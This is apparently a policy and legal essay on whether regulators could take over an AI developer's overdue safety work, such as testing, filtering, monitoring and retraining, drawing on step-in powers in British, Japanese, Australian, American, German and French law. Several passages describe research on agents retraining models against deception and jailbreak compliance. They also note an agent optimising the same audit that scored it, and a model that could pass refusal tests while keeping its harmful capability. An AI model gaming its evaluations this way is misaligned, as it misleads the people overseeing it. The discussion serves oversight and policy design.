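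METR's investigation gives some idea of how expensive close analysis can be. Ordinary chats are much shorter than those transcripts, but several million people use Tarn's model every day. An outside monitor could probably catch known patterns of misuse fairly soon, but would take longer to match Tarn's judgement about unusual cases.

How easily an outsider could fix a security hole depends on where it is. If the flaw is in widely used software and the maker has released an update, any competent security engineer could install it. If the flaw is in software that Tarn wrote to run its own training, the engineer must first learn how that system works, and a careless repair could interrupt the service or open another hole. Both repairs need little computing power but require administrator rights on Tarn's machines. The regulator can check either repair by having someone try the same attack again.

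Outside engineers could build shutdown controls, but only if they had a list of every place where Tarn runs the model. They could then test the controls in a drill.

### Filters and retraining

A filter that checks users' requests or a model's answers can be software separate from the model. OpenAI, for example, let METR's investigators use GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters switched off. A contractor could therefore build a filter for Tarn's model without access to its weights. The contractor would need examples of dangerous requests, black-box access to the model for testing, and some computing power to train the filter.

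The regulator could judge the work by counting how many dangerous requests get through and how many harmless ones the filter blocks. Tarn has an advantage in avoiding wrongly blocked requests because it knows what its customers normally ask. Outsiders have some relevant experience, since OpenAI and Anthropic have let British and American government institutes probe several versions of their filters. But finding weaknesses in a filter is easier than running one for millions of people. The contractor would have to install the filter on Tarn's servers and run it on every request, so the task is only partly replaceable.

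The best evidence on whether outsiders could retrain a model comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study done largely at Anthropic. In it, AI agents worked to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's refusals). Each agent proposed a training method, tried it, looked at the score and tried again.

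The main experiments used small models whose weights anyone can download. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on a single data-centre chip. The agents could not train the model to copy a stronger one. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, according to a summary by Anthropic. They also improved performance on all ten problems in a test the agents had never seen.

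The agents did better than the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems the researchers tried. Chen and colleagues admit that this is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Someone with a small model's weights, modest computing power and a good test could probably reduce some of the model's known faults without its developer's help. Anthropic has released the software for running the agents, so a regulator's contractor could use the same approach.

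Chen and colleagues also tested a harder case, a frontier model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

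The 65% figure probably overstates the result, because the agent was trying to raise its score on the same kind of automated audit that produced the figure. The agent also had more help than an outsider would, since Anthropic supplied the weights and computing power. It could create training data but could not change the training method. The experiment suggests that someone other than the usual team can produce useful material for retraining. It did not test whether an outsider could retrain a closed model if the developer refused to help.

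Even a good score might not mean that the model was safe. Chen and colleagues checked for damage only to mathematics, college-level knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, so retraining could have harmed other abilities without anyone noticing. They also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that where people find safety research hard to check, automated work may look convincing but contain serious errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice. A contractor might train Tarn's model to refuse every break-in request in the test while leaving it just as capable of breaking in. Tarn could make the same mistake, but its staff should have a better idea of where else to look. For now, an outsider can at best partly replace the developer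 in retraining a frontier model.

### The developer's own risk framework

Anyone with time, some expertise, and Tarn's plans and test results could write a document entitled "Tarn's risk framework", using almost no computing power. But a framework also commits the developer to certain actions, such as delaying a release if a test goes badly. A contractor cannot make that commitment for Tarn, and a regulator that wrote the framework and made it binding would be giving Tarn an order. The legal result would differ from Tarn making its own commitment, so the task fails the German test.

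A safety case is a little easier for someone else to produce. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that the developer normally writes it and somebody else reviews it. The paper describes this arrangement as efficient because developers have more information and expertise, some of which may be difficult to pass on. An outsider could still assemble much of the evidence and point out where the argument fails, even if Tarn would have to supply some of the reasoning.

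### Can safety work be separated from development?

Tarn might object that safety work can't be divided into separate tasks. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, its training method and the software around it, and the same people may work on all of these. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. Because of that risk, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on all ten problems together, and they rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. Some decisions, such as what to leave out of the original training data, may be impossible to change without building a new model.

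This is a good argument against letting a contractor retrain the model alone. It is a much weaker argument against letting a contractor evaluate it, because testers can find out whether a model breaks into a network without knowing how to build the model. Developers have voluntarily given outsiders much of this work, including the testing of filters and the investigation of a major incident.

Tarn may have made some of the work harder to separate, for example by keeping poor records or by leaving important knowledge in one engineer's head. A legislature could require developers to keep logs and documentation good enough for an outsider to take over particular tasks. This would take work even if the regulator never stepped in, but it would also help Tarn if that engineer left.

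The German test has no category for partly replaceable acts, but a regulator could often divide a duty into smaller ones. For example, a contractor could build the filter while the regulator used penalty payments or direct force to make Tarn allow its installation. This works only if each part is useful and somebody can check it.

The table assumes that the outsider gets the access listed.

| Task | Access and inside knowledge needed | Computing power | Would the result match the developer's own? |
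|---|---|---|---|
| **Replaceable** | | | |
| Evaluation | Deep access, with and without safeguards; earlier test results | Enough for thousands of runs | Yes, though a reassuring result is less certain than an alarming one |
| Audit | Records and staff | Little | Yes; the law already expects an outsider |
| Public warning | The facts | None | Yes, except for disclosures about what the developer knew |
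| Reconstructing an incident | Logs, transcripts and staff | Potentially a lot | Probably, if the records are complete |
| **Partly replaceable** | | | |
| Finding an incident's cause in training | Training data and earlier versions of the model | Possibly very high | Unknown |
| Monitoring use | Live conversations and customer records | Grows with use | For known patterns of misuse, probably; for unusual cases, not at first |
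| Fixing a security hole | Administrator's rights; knowledge of the system | Little | Yes for standard software; less certain for the developer's own |
| Adding a filter | Black-box access to build it; the developer's servers to run it | Moderate, but continuous | Possibly, with more harmless requests blocked |
| Retraining a frontier model | Weights, training systems and knowledge of side effects | Probably high | Unproven without the developer's help |
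| **Non-replaceable** | | | |
| Writing the developer's risk framework | The developer's plans and its authority to commit itself | Little | No |
| Reporting an incident that only the developer knows about | Knowledge of the incident | None | No |

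## Whether the regulator must first find a wilful refusal

Even if a contractor could run Tarn's overdue cyber test, a legislature has to decide what the regulator must prove before sending one in. It could require proof of wilful refusal, a deliberate decision not to do what the firm knows it must do. British, Japanese, Australian and American laws all allow an authority to take over somebody's work, or even their whole business, without that proof. The argument for requiring it is still serious, because the regulator might be wrong about what the firm is required to do, or might have a political motive.

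### Why the work is missing

Tarn's results could be missing for any of four reasons.

Tarn may have refused to produce the test results. In that case, its managers know the test is due and have the people to run it, but decide not to, perhaps because they would lose a large contract if the result were bad.

Or Tarn may be unable to run the test. Its testers may have left for a rival, or it may lack the computing power. If it is insolvent (unable to pay its debts), whoever controls its finances may not want to spend its last cash on a safety test. The model could stay online for months while creditors look for a buyer.

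Tarn may simply be late. It started the test in February, the software broke twice, and it now expects results in June.

Or Tarn may honestly believe it has already done what the law requires. Suppose it tested a model in November and released a slightly improved version in February. Tarn thinks the November test covers both versions, but the regulator thinks the February version is a new model and needs its own test.

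An honest dispute differs from the other cases because Tarn may be right, and then there is no overdue task to take over. Requiring the regulator to show a breach already protects Tarn when it is right, whereas requiring the regulator to show wilful refusal would also protect Tarn when it was sincere but wrong.

In practice, a developer's reasons for not doing the work overlap. A firm that dismisses its testers in the autumn to save money really will be unable to test in the spring. After Tarn has asked to move a deadline four times, its requests start to look like a refusal. A manager who does not want to run a test can probably get legal advice that the law is unclear.

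The regulator knows only that nothing has arrived. Most of the evidence about why is in Tarn's emails and budgets, and in its staff's memories.

### What the statutes require

British product-safety law does not require the regulator to find a wilful refusal. Under regulation 15 of *The General Product Safety Regulations 2005*, an authority with reasonable grounds to believe that consumers have a dangerous product may serve a recall notice on the business responsible. If the business "has failed to comply with it", for whatever reason, the authority may itself do what the notice could have required, such as contacting buyers or collecting the product. It may also do so if it cannot identify anybody to serve. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, still describes the power this way.

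The business's effort does matter to whether it has complied, because a recall notice requires it only to use "reasonable endeavours" to get the product back. A nearly bankrupt toy maker that emailed every customer it could find, and recovered a tenth of the toys, could argue that it had complied. If that argument succeeded, the authority could not step in on the ground of non-compliance, even though most of the toys were still in people's homes. A legislature that wanted to avoid this problem in AI law would have to require Tarn to produce a test result, not merely to try.

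The British rules also let the business raise an honest dispute before the notice arrives. The business can require the authority to seek advice from an expert, chosen by the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, on whether the product is dangerous and whether a recall would be proportionate. The authority must consider the advice but does not have to follow it, and it can skip this stage if the risk is serious and urgent.

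Japanese law requires more than a failure to act. Article 2 of the Japanese Government's *Law for Administrative Execution by Proxy* (1948) covers only acts that somebody else could perform, much as German law does. The authority may take over such an act if the person responsible has not done it, it is "difficult to insure" that they will, and leaving it undone would be "greatly prejudicial to the public interest".

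None of these conditions depends on motive. The authority must predict whether the work will get done and judge how much it matters. If Tarn could show that its results would arrive in June, the authority might struggle to argue that performance was difficult to ensure, unless waiting until June was unacceptable.

The public interest condition could be hard to apply to AI, since the regulator would need the missing test to show whether the model is dangerous. But the harm in Article 2 is that of leaving the work undone, so a regulator could argue that it is harmful enough for several million people to use a model whose cyber capabilities nobody has measured. That argument would be much weaker for a model with 500 users, unless one of them might steal it or use it for an attack.

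Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act deals with emergencies, such as a cyberattack on an electricity company. Under section 35AB, a minister may authorise a government agency to intervene only if satisfied that the company is "unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps to respond to the incident" (Australian Government, 2026). The same condition applies to authorising an order that tells the company what to do.

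The minister does not have to decide whether a company is "unwilling" or "unable". This is useful when officials can see that the company is not doing safety work but cannot tell whether its managers refuse to do it or its engineers don't know how.

The wording also avoids the toy maker's argument, at least on a natural reading. A company can be unable to take a reasonable step, so "reasonable" cannot mean only what that company can do. For example, a firm with no security engineers would be unable to take reasonable steps, however hard its remaining staff worked.

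The condition is harder to apply when a company honestly disagrees with the agency. Suppose the agency wants an electricity company to disconnect some computers, and the company is unwilling because it believes this would cause a blackout. The condition is met only if disconnecting them is a reasonable step. The company's sincerity does not decide this, though its reasons might. When a company is slow, the question is similarly whether reasonable steps would have included moving faster.

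If two or more companies are responsible for the asset, the minister must consider them together. This could matter when an AI developer rents its computers from a cloud company. If Tarn could not shut down a model but the cloud company could and would, the two together would be able to respond.

The other safeguards in section 35AB do not depend on fault. The incident must have caused, or be likely to cause, serious prejudice to the country's stability, defence or security, unless a declared national emergency already covers it. There must be no existing regulatory system that could provide a practical and effective response. Before an agency intervenes, the minister must also be satisfied that ordering the company to act would not work, and that the intervention is reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. The prime minister and the defence minister must agree. A missed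 deadline for a test would fall far short of these conditions, so legislators drafting AI laws could adopt the phrase "unwilling or unable" without the other safeguards.

American financial law mentions wilfulness but does not require it. A conservator takes control of a troubled bank and runs it. According to OpenJurist's *12 USC 203*, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, may appoint one on finding that "1 or more" of the grounds listed in 12 U.S.C. 1821(c)(5) exist.

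A parallel list in 12 U.S.C. 4617 covers the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Its grounds include having fewer assets than debts, being in an unsafe condition to do business, concealing records, and "any willful violation of a cease and desist order that has become final".

So a regulator that cannot prove wilfulness can use another ground, such as insolvency, which is enough by itself even if the company has done nothing wrong. Wilfulness is not required even though a conservator takes over the whole company, whereas Tarn's regulator would take over one test. The comparison is imperfect because a failing financial firm can lose other people's money very quickly, so delay might do more damage there than in an ordinary dispute about testing.

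The clause on wilful violation also shows how to make wilfulness easier to prove, because it applies to disobedience of a specific, final order. A company that ignores such an order can hardly claim it didn't know what to do. Proving that Tarn wilfully broke a general duty to test "new models" would be much harder, because Tarn could say it had read the phrase differently.

### Norwich and the council houses

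In 1981 the British government had a similar dispute with local councils. The Housing Act 1980 gave council tenants the right to buy their homes. The council had to accept the tenant's right, value the home, and send the tenant an offer, known as a section 10 notice. The Conservative government was eager for councils to sell, but some Labour councils had little enthusiasm for doing so.

Hansard's *council house sales* (1981) records the government's explanation of section 23 to Parliament in April 1981. The minister could intervene if he thought that tenants "have or may have difficulty" in buying their homes effectively and without delay, and he could then take over a sale. As described, the test depends on the tenants' difficulty, not on the council's intentions.

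Tenants in Norwich, a Labour city, began complaining to the government in February 1981 about delays in buying their council homes. The government asked the council for figures in April, met it three times, and sent it a formal warning on 28 July. By the end of October the council had accepted 884 tenants' right to buy but still had 652 offers to send. Tenants were waiting about a year for an offer. The council expected to finish the outstanding valuations by June 1982, except possibly for some difficult cases, of which it had identified 101.

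On 3 December the environment secretary, Michael Heseltine, told the House of Commons that he had sent Norwich a notice of intervention. He said Norwich was among the slowest of the councils his department had taken up, and its forecast was worse than that of any other council he had formally warned.

Labour MPs were furious (Hansard, 1981). Gerald Kaufman, replying for the party, said that Norwich was sending offers seven times as fast as earlier in the year, that the council and the minister differed by only four months, and that nobody had proved the council had broken the law. Heseltine answered that the four months covered only the straightforward cases, and invited the House to ask how slow the earlier rate had been.

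David Ennals, one of the city's MPs, made much the same defence in a written question, saying that Norwich was carrying out the Act and sending 60 offers a month. The housing minister, in Hansard's *right to buy*, disputed neither claim and replied only that the government was establishing whether tenants had difficulty. A council could apparently face intervention even if it was trying to carry out the Act and was improving.

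Norwich went to court, and the Court of Appeal gave its decision on 9 February 1982. *Regina v. Secretary of State for the Environment* (1982) lists the issues, which included whether courts could review the minister's decision, whether tenants were really having difficulty, and whether it was proper to use the district valuer, a government official, to assess prices. The question about the valuer looks more like a dispute over how to do the work than a refusal to do it.

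The section 23 test, as ministers described it, did not mention reasonableness, though a council in this position might naturally argue that a minister may take over its work only if it has behaved unreasonably. Parliament had used that condition elsewhere, for example in section 68 of the Education Act 1944, which let the minister give directions to a local education authority if satisfied that it had acted, or was proposing to act, "unreasonably". A court that required unreasonableness under the housing power would have been adding a condition Parliament had left out.

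The court upheld the notice of intervention, but that alone does not settle the argument about reasonableness, because the judges could also have upheld it by requiring unreasonable conduct and finding that Norwich had acted unreasonably. Parliament's next step is a better guide to what the power means. Section 164 of the *Housing Act 1985* again let the minister act "where it appears to him" that tenants had or might have difficulty. The test still concerned the tenants' difficulty and did not include the landlord's conduct.

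On 23 February, Heseltine told Parliament that he was keeping the notice in force but would let the council process the sales on his conditions, instead of sending officials to sell Norwich's houses (Hansard, 1982). The council had to send every outstanding offer by 31 March, including the difficult ones, and generally complete sales by 30 June where it had already accepted the tenant's right. It had to refer questions of discretion to him, report weekly, open its files, and give one of his staff a desk in city hall. The council accepted these conditions, which also required it to pay the government's costs from 7 December 1981.

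The new timetable brought the straightforward offers forward by perhaps three months and gave the difficult ones a deadline for the first time. For Tarn, this suggests that a credible power to step in may get the firm to do the work itself, under close supervision. But securing the timetable took a year of complaints, meetings and litigation, and Heseltine did not have to prove anything about the council's motives.

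### How the triggers would work for Tarn

The table shows how each wording would apply to Tarn's overdue test. The last row adds a hypothetical law that requires wilful refusal in every case.

| Trigger | Refusal | Inability | Delay | Honest dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK recall rules: "has failed to comply" with a notice | Yes | Yes, unless Tarn owed only reasonable efforts and made them | Yes, once the notice's deadline has passed | Yes, if Tarn is wrong about its duty |
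| Japan, Article 2: performance "difficult to insure" and the omission "greatly prejudicial to the public interest" | Yes, if the harm is great enough | Yes, if the harm is great enough | Probably not, if results will arrive soon enough | Yes, if Tarn is wrong and the harm is great enough |
| Australia, section 35AB: "unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps" | Yes | Yes | Only if reasonable steps would include moving faster | Only if Tarn has rejected a reasonable step |
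| US, 12 U.S.C. 4617: any one of several grounds | Yes, if Tarn wilfully violates a final order | Only on another ground, such as insolvency | Only if the delay violates a final order wilfully, or another ground exists | Not until an order is final, unless another ground exists |
| UK right to buy: people "have or may have difficulty" in getting what the duty should give them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, possibly even if Tarn is right |
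| Wilful refusal in every case | Yes | No | No | No |

The right-to-buy wording is too loose for AI. If a regulator could step in because the public "may have difficulty" obtaining a test result, it might do so without showing that Tarn owed one. A requirement of wilful refusal is too narrow, because it covers only one of the four cases.

### The case for requiring wilfulness

Stepping in is intrusive. Outside testers would work close to Tarn's weights, take up its engineers' time, and learn things that a competitor would pay for. It may seem unfair to impose this on a firm that has only missed a deadline.

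But Tarn's state of mind is a poor measure of how much intrusion it should have to accept. If a tester leaks the weights, Tarn loses just as much whether it refused to run the test or was merely late. A limit on the intrusion itself would protect Tarn better. The Australian minister, for example, must consider how an intervention would affect the asset's operation, and what other consequences it might have, before deciding that the intervention is proportionate.

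A better reason to require wilfulness is that two competent teams may honestly disagree about how much testing is enough. If a regulator could step in whenever it thought a test inadequate, it could gradually replace every developer's methods with its own. Developers would learn to run whatever test the regulator liked, which would be a real loss if that test missed something.

A requirement of wilfulness would prevent this, but it would also protect people who are sincerely but badly mistaken. Suppose Tarn's chief scientist is convinced that language models will never be any good at breaking into networks, and that testing for it is a waste of money. If Tarn's lawyers had also persuaded themselves that the duty to test did not apply, Tarn's failure to test would not be a decision to ignore a known duty. The chief scientist's sincerity would not protect the model's users or the owners of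 the networks it might attack.

An independent technical expert, similar to the one in the British recall rules, seems a better way to protect developers that disagree with the regulator. The expert could judge whether Tarn's November test covered the February version. Tarn would not be in breach if it did, and would otherwise have had a fair hearing on the disputed point. The expert would have to work fast, and finding one with no ties to a developer might be difficult.

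A government could also abuse this power politically, by sending testers to a developer that had criticised it and leaving a friendlier rival alone. Labour MPs accused Heseltine of that kind of favouritism. Ennals called the Norwich decision "deliberate party political discrimination", and Kaufman claimed that 53 Conservative councils had sold no houses. Heseltine said he would have acted against a council of any party. He explained that the council in his housing minister's constituency, which Kaufman had mentioned, was selling under an older voluntary scheme and had made offers on 86% of its live applications. Neither Kaufman's figures nor Heseltine's denial settles whether the decision was biased.

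It is not clear that requiring wilfulness would have helped. The MPs mostly complained about why Heseltine had picked Norwich. If he had been allowed to act only against councils deliberately obstructing sales, he could still have picked a Labour council from among them. A hostile minister might even prefer a test about motives, because accusing a council of bad faith does more political damage than accusing it of slowness.

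Published figures make this kind of abuse easier to detect. Heseltine compared Norwich with other councils, and because he published the numbers, his opponents could dispute them. An AI regulator could publish how late each developer's results were and which developers it had warned. If it stepped in at Tarn after 30 days but ignored a rival for 200, Tarn could use those figures as evidence in court.

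### The case against

Proving a company's state of mind takes time. Tarn's decision may have involved a chief executive, a safety team, a product manager and several lawyers, who may have had different reasons. The regulator would need their messages, and Tarn might argue that the lawyers' messages were confidential. Then somebody would have to decide whose state of mind counted as Tarn's. In Norwich, about ten months passed between the first complaints and the notice of intervention, even without such an inquiry. A frontier developer could release several more models in that time.

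The risk also does not depend on the developer's motive. If Tarn's model can break into hospital networks, the hospitals are in the same danger whether Tarn refused to test it, ran out of money, or misread the statute. The regulator steps in to get the missing work done, so it seems odd to require a finding about motive, which has no effect on the results of that work.

Perhaps the worst consequence of requiring a wilful refusal is that an incapable firm would escape intervention. A developer with no competent testers cannot wilfully refuse to run a test it does not know how to run, yet its models are the ones that most need outside testing. The rule would also reward managers who avoided legal advice and wrote down as little as possible, because a deliberate decision would be harder to prove against them than against managers who discussed their duties openly.

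A regulator may need the power to impose help on an incapable firm, because such a firm will not always welcome it. Sometimes it will. G4S, for example, accepted that it could not improve HMP Birmingham, a prison it ran, enough alone. But a struggling firm may not admit that it is struggling, especially if it is trying to raise money. And the person who has taken charge of an insolvent developer may have a duty to get as much as possible for its creditors, who would gain nothing from a test that might make the model worthless.

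### Letting fault decide only the penalty

These arguments support a compromise in which the regulator can step in without proving fault but must prove it before punishing the firm. The EU's AI Act already separates intervention from punishment, since only its fines depend on intent or negligence.

Under Australia's critical infrastructure law, a company must obey a direction to hand over information "to the extent that the entity is capable of doing so", or face a civil penalty. A company that cannot obey therefore does not owe the penalty, but its inability may allow an agency to intervene. American hazardous-waste law also has a "sufficient cause" defence for firms that disobey a clean-up order.

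The compromise works easily when a developer has refused to do the work. The testers go in at once, and the regulator spends the following months gathering evidence for a fine.

This approach also works fairly well when a company is unable to do the test. The regulator gets the test done and does not waste effort fining a company that has no money. If Tarn had dismissed its testers knowing that a test was due, the regulator could seek a penalty for that decision, but it could have the test done before settling whether Tarn knew.

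Cases of delay need more care. If Tarn will finish its own test in three weeks, sending in outsiders who need a month would produce a later result and distract Tarn's engineers. A rule that let the regulator step in solely because a deadline had passed would allow this. Japan's condition that performance be difficult to ensure helps prevent it, because the regulator must consider whether Tarn is likely to finish in time.

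The compromise has a weakness when the dispute is honest. Tarn would avoid the fine, but the regulator would get its way before anybody had decided who was right. How much that matters depends on the task. If the testers run an evaluation and a court later decides that Tarn never owed it, Tarn has lost some staff time and secrecy but can get the bill refunded. If a contractor has retrained the model, Tarn can restore the old weights, but its customers may have spent months with a worse product and some may have left.

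A legislature could allow evaluations to go ahead during a dispute but require an independent decision before anyone altered a model over the developer's objection. That requirement would probably need an exception for urgent risks, as in the British recall rules. The developer would have some protection for its technical judgement without being able to stop a test merely by disagreeing with it.

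Stepping in differs from punishing because Tarn would be paying for work that it owed anyway and would have had to fund itself, whereas a fine comes on top of that cost. Tarn might also object that this distinction is artificial, because it would experience the bill and the testers in its building as a punishment. The objection has some force, particularly if the press reports the intervention. If the regulator charged much more than the work was worth, the bill would in effect become a fine, and the regulator should then have to prove fault.

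Another problem is that Tarn's staff may not talk freely to testers if their answers could later support a fine. Under the Australian law's rules on information directions, a company cannot withhold information on the ground that it might incriminate the company, but the authorities generally cannot use what it hands over as evidence against it, except in cases about false information or disobeying the direction. An AI law could do the same. This would make some wilful refusals harder to punish, since the most revealing documents might be among those Tarn had handed over, but the protection is probably still worthwhile if the test is urgent.

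A sensible test would let the regulator do the work if Tarn owes a specific task, has missed the deadline in a written warning, and is unlikely to finish soon enough given the risk. The regulator would have to prove all three, but could do so mostly from its own records and whatever Tarn chose to report about its progress.

The regulator would still want to know why the work was missing, so that it could plan its visit. Engineers at a firm that has run out of testers might be glad to help the regulator's staff, but at a firm that has refused to do the work, the regulator should expect missing passwords, slow connections and many lawyers.

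## Warning, time to comply and review by courts

If the regulator decides that Tarn owes a cyber test and is unlikely to finish it soon enough, it must still warn Tarn, give Tarn a last chance to run the test, and let Tarn challenge the decision in court. Several million people keep using the model while this happens. German and American law suggest that a few weeks' warning is enough for a missing test, and that most of the legal challenge can wait until after the regulator has acted. But a judge should probably approve before anyone deletes the model.

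### The ordinary course in Germany

Under Germany's federal Administrative Enforcement Act, enforcement starts with an order specifying exactly what the firm must do. Although a statute already requires Tarn to test its models, a German authority would first have to order it to test the February version and deliver the results by a certain date. This extra step is useful because it shows early whether Tarn and the authority disagree about which version needs testing.

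The authority usually cannot enforce the order at once. According to the student law site juraexamen.info, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia allows enforcement only if the order is final, meaning the firm can no longer challenge it, or if a challenge would not suspend it. The federal rule is the same. German firms normally have a month to object, and an objection normally suspends the order. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can declare the order immediately enforceable and give its reasons. The firm can then ask a court to restore the suspension.

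The authority next warns the firm, and it may include the warning in the order itself. Under section 13 of the federal Act, the warning must be in writing and set a deadline that the firm can fairly be expected to meet. If the authority plans to have someone else do the work, it must also give a provisional estimate of the cost. It can charge more later if the work costs more than estimated.

Tarn would also learn something about the regulator's plans from the estimate. A figure of $2 million might mean a month of testing with deep access to the model, while $50,000 might mean a few days of sending it requests. Tarn could compare the figure with the cost of running its own test and object early if the plan looked excessive.

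Some Bavarian court cases show how long these deadlines can be. In one, a district office gave a forest owner 22 days to deal with bark beetles and estimated that doing it for him would cost €65,000 (Gesetze Bayern, 2020). In a waste case, the owner had 39 days to clear his land, and the estimated cost of €10,500 fell due before the work began (Gesetze Bayern, 2023). In a third case, a builder's containers and materials were still there three months after an order to remove them, and the authority set a new deadline less than four weeks after its inspection (Gesetze Bayern, 2024).

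The longest deadline was for the most obviously dangerous problem. A landowner in another case from Gesetze Bayern (2020) had nearly 12 weeks to have a specialist firm use nets to secure rocks that were at risk of falling. Netting rocks presumably takes more planning than removing rubbish, and beetles spread quickly in spring. The authorities seem to have considered both how long the job would take and how dangerous it was to wait. These are only four cases, and all went to court, so they may not be typical.

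#### When there is no time for a warning

Under section 6 of the federal Act, an authority may act without an order or a warning if this is necessary to avert an imminent danger. It must still act within its legal powers, so an emergency would not allow the regulator to make Tarn install a filter if it otherwise had no power to do so.

A missing test would rarely be an emergency by itself, because nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. It would be an emergency if criminals were using the model to break into hospital networks and nobody at Tarn was answering the phone. In that case, the regulator could have a filter installed the same day, if the law let it require one. But a regulator that had ignored the missing results for four months would find it hard to justify not waiting another week.

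### Doing the work and destroying what exists

Under Article 1222 of the French Civil Code, a creditor who has given the debtor formal notice may have the owed work done, within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, and claim the money back. But the creditor needs a judge's permission to destroy something the debtor made in breach of the contract.

Before a reform in 2016, a creditor needed permission both to do the work the debtor had left undone and to destroy what the debtor had built. The reform kept the requirement only for destruction. If a creditor hires a roofer and a court later decides that the debtor never owed a roof, the creditor has to bear the roofer's bill, but if the creditor has demolished the debtor's building, the court cannot undo the demolition.

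The article governs private contracts, so it would not bind an AI regulator, but its distinction between doing owed work and destroying something is useful. Running Tarn's missing test is owed work, whereas deleting the model's weights is destruction, since Tarn might have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training and could not be sure of getting the same model by training again. Deletion would also make it impossible to run the test.

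Even under the French rule, a judge probably could not approve deletion in Tarn's case. The rule covers things made in breach of a duty, such as a wall that a contract forbade. A model trained despite a legal ban would be similar. But Tarn was allowed to train its model, and its breach was failing to test it.

Retraining counts as destruction only if the contractor overwrites the last copy of the old weights. In that case, the regulator should need the same permission as it would to delete the weights.

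Deletion could conceivably be urgent, for instance if thieves were about to copy the weights. Even then, the regulator could usually have the machines disconnected, or move the only copy to secure storage, and ask a judge the next morning about deleting the weights.

### The American law on hazardous waste

The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA) combines most parts of a step-in power. People often call it Superfund, after the fund that pays for clean-ups. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explained how the Act works in *General Electric Co. v. Jackson* (2010).

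When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides a site needs cleaning up, it has four options. It can negotiate a settlement with the companies that may be responsible, or ask a court to make them do the work. Under section 104, it can do the work itself with money from the fund. Under section 106, it can order the companies to do it. The EPA does not have to issue an order before it starts its own clean-up.

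To issue an order, the EPA must determine that there "may be an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. Because of the word "may", the agency need not prove that anybody will be hurt. Similar wording would suit an AI regulator that lacks a test to prove a danger. The EPA must also compile a record of its reasons, notify the public and invite comments, so a company can usually make its case before the agency issues the order.

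Under section 107, as published on govinfo, the responsible parties owe the government all its clean-up costs, with interest, as long as the work was not inconsistent with the national contingency plan, the government's rulebook for clean-ups. Liability is strict, so a company may have to pay even if it was careful.

A company can obey an order and ask for its money back afterwards. Under the U.S. Code's *Abatement actions* section, it must apply within 60 days of finishing the work. If the EPA refuses, the company has 30 days to sue. It can recover its reasonable costs with interest if it proves that it was not liable. Even a liable company can recover the cost of any work that the EPA chose arbitrarily or unlawfully.

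If the company refuses, the EPA may sue to enforce the order, or clean up the site and sue for the cost. A company that refuses without "sufficient cause" also risks daily fines and, if the EPA did the work, punitive damages of one to three times what the fund spent.

#### One clean-up in figures

Suppose the EPA orders a paint company to remove leaking drums, a job that costs $2 million whoever does it. The company refuses, so the EPA removes the drums and sues 200 days after the violation began.

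The company owes the $2 million if it is liable. If it also lacked sufficient cause, the court may add punitive damages of $2 million to $6 million. The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, decided in *United States v. Parsons* (ELR, 1991) that these damages come on top of the clean-up costs. The total can therefore reach $8 million, four times what the EPA spent.

The daily fine was up to $37,500 in 2010, so 200 days of fines could add $7.5 million. The government has sought both fines and punitive damages in the same case, according to a decision that ELR reproduces. If it did both here, the worst result for the paint company would be $15.5 million.

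| What the company does | What the court finds | What the company pays in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | Not liable | Nothing, after a refund with interest |
| Obeys | Liable, and the EPA chose the work properly | $2 million |
| Refuses | Not liable | Nothing |
| Refuses | Liable, but with sufficient cause to refuse | $2 million |
| Refuses | Liable, without sufficient cause | $2 million to $15.5 million, depending on what the court adds |

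Legal fees aside, refusing never leaves the company better off in the end. It only lets the company keep its $2 million until a court has ruled. A cautious company might therefore obey even if it thought the order was wrong. This pressure to obey makes the scheme effective, and General Electric complained about it.

### General Electric's challenge

A company cannot challenge an order in court as soon as it receives one. Section 113(h), which the D.C. Circuit (2004) quoted in an earlier round of General Electric's case, bars federal courts from reviewing an order or the EPA's own clean-up, with five exceptions. The main ones let a company raise its objections when the EPA sues it, or when it sues for reimbursement after finishing the work. Congress added the bar in 1986, when lawsuits were delaying clean-ups and using up money meant for them.

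General Electric had received at least 68 of these orders, and sued in 2000. It argued that the scheme violated due process, the constitutional guarantee that the government will not take a person's liberty or property without a fair procedure. It said the penalties for refusing were so severe that a company had to spend money obeying an order before any neutral judge had heard its case.

The court agreed that the money was property that the Constitution protects. It also accepted that penalties large enough to scare people out of going to court would be unconstitutional. But it found that CERCLA gives companies enough protection. A company that refuses to comply gets a hearing before it pays anything, because the EPA has to sue. The judge then decides, without deferring to the EPA, whether the company is liable. If the company loses, it can still escape the penalties by showing sufficient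 cause, and the judge can decline to impose them even without sufficient cause.

In *U.S. EPA's Use of CERCLA Section 106 Administrative Orders Upheld*, the law firm Seyfarth thinks the decision may have broadened the defence. Seyfarth reads the ruling to mean that reasonable grounds for contesting an order count as sufficient cause, even if the company turns out to be wrong.

General Electric also argued that an order immediately lowers a company's share price, damages its brand and makes it more expensive to borrow. A lower court had found that these losses could run to millions of dollars. The appeals court held that due process did not protect against them, because they came from the market's reaction and the order took away no legal right. A developer that received a public warning about a missing safety test would probably have the same difficulty claiming due process protection against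 such losses.

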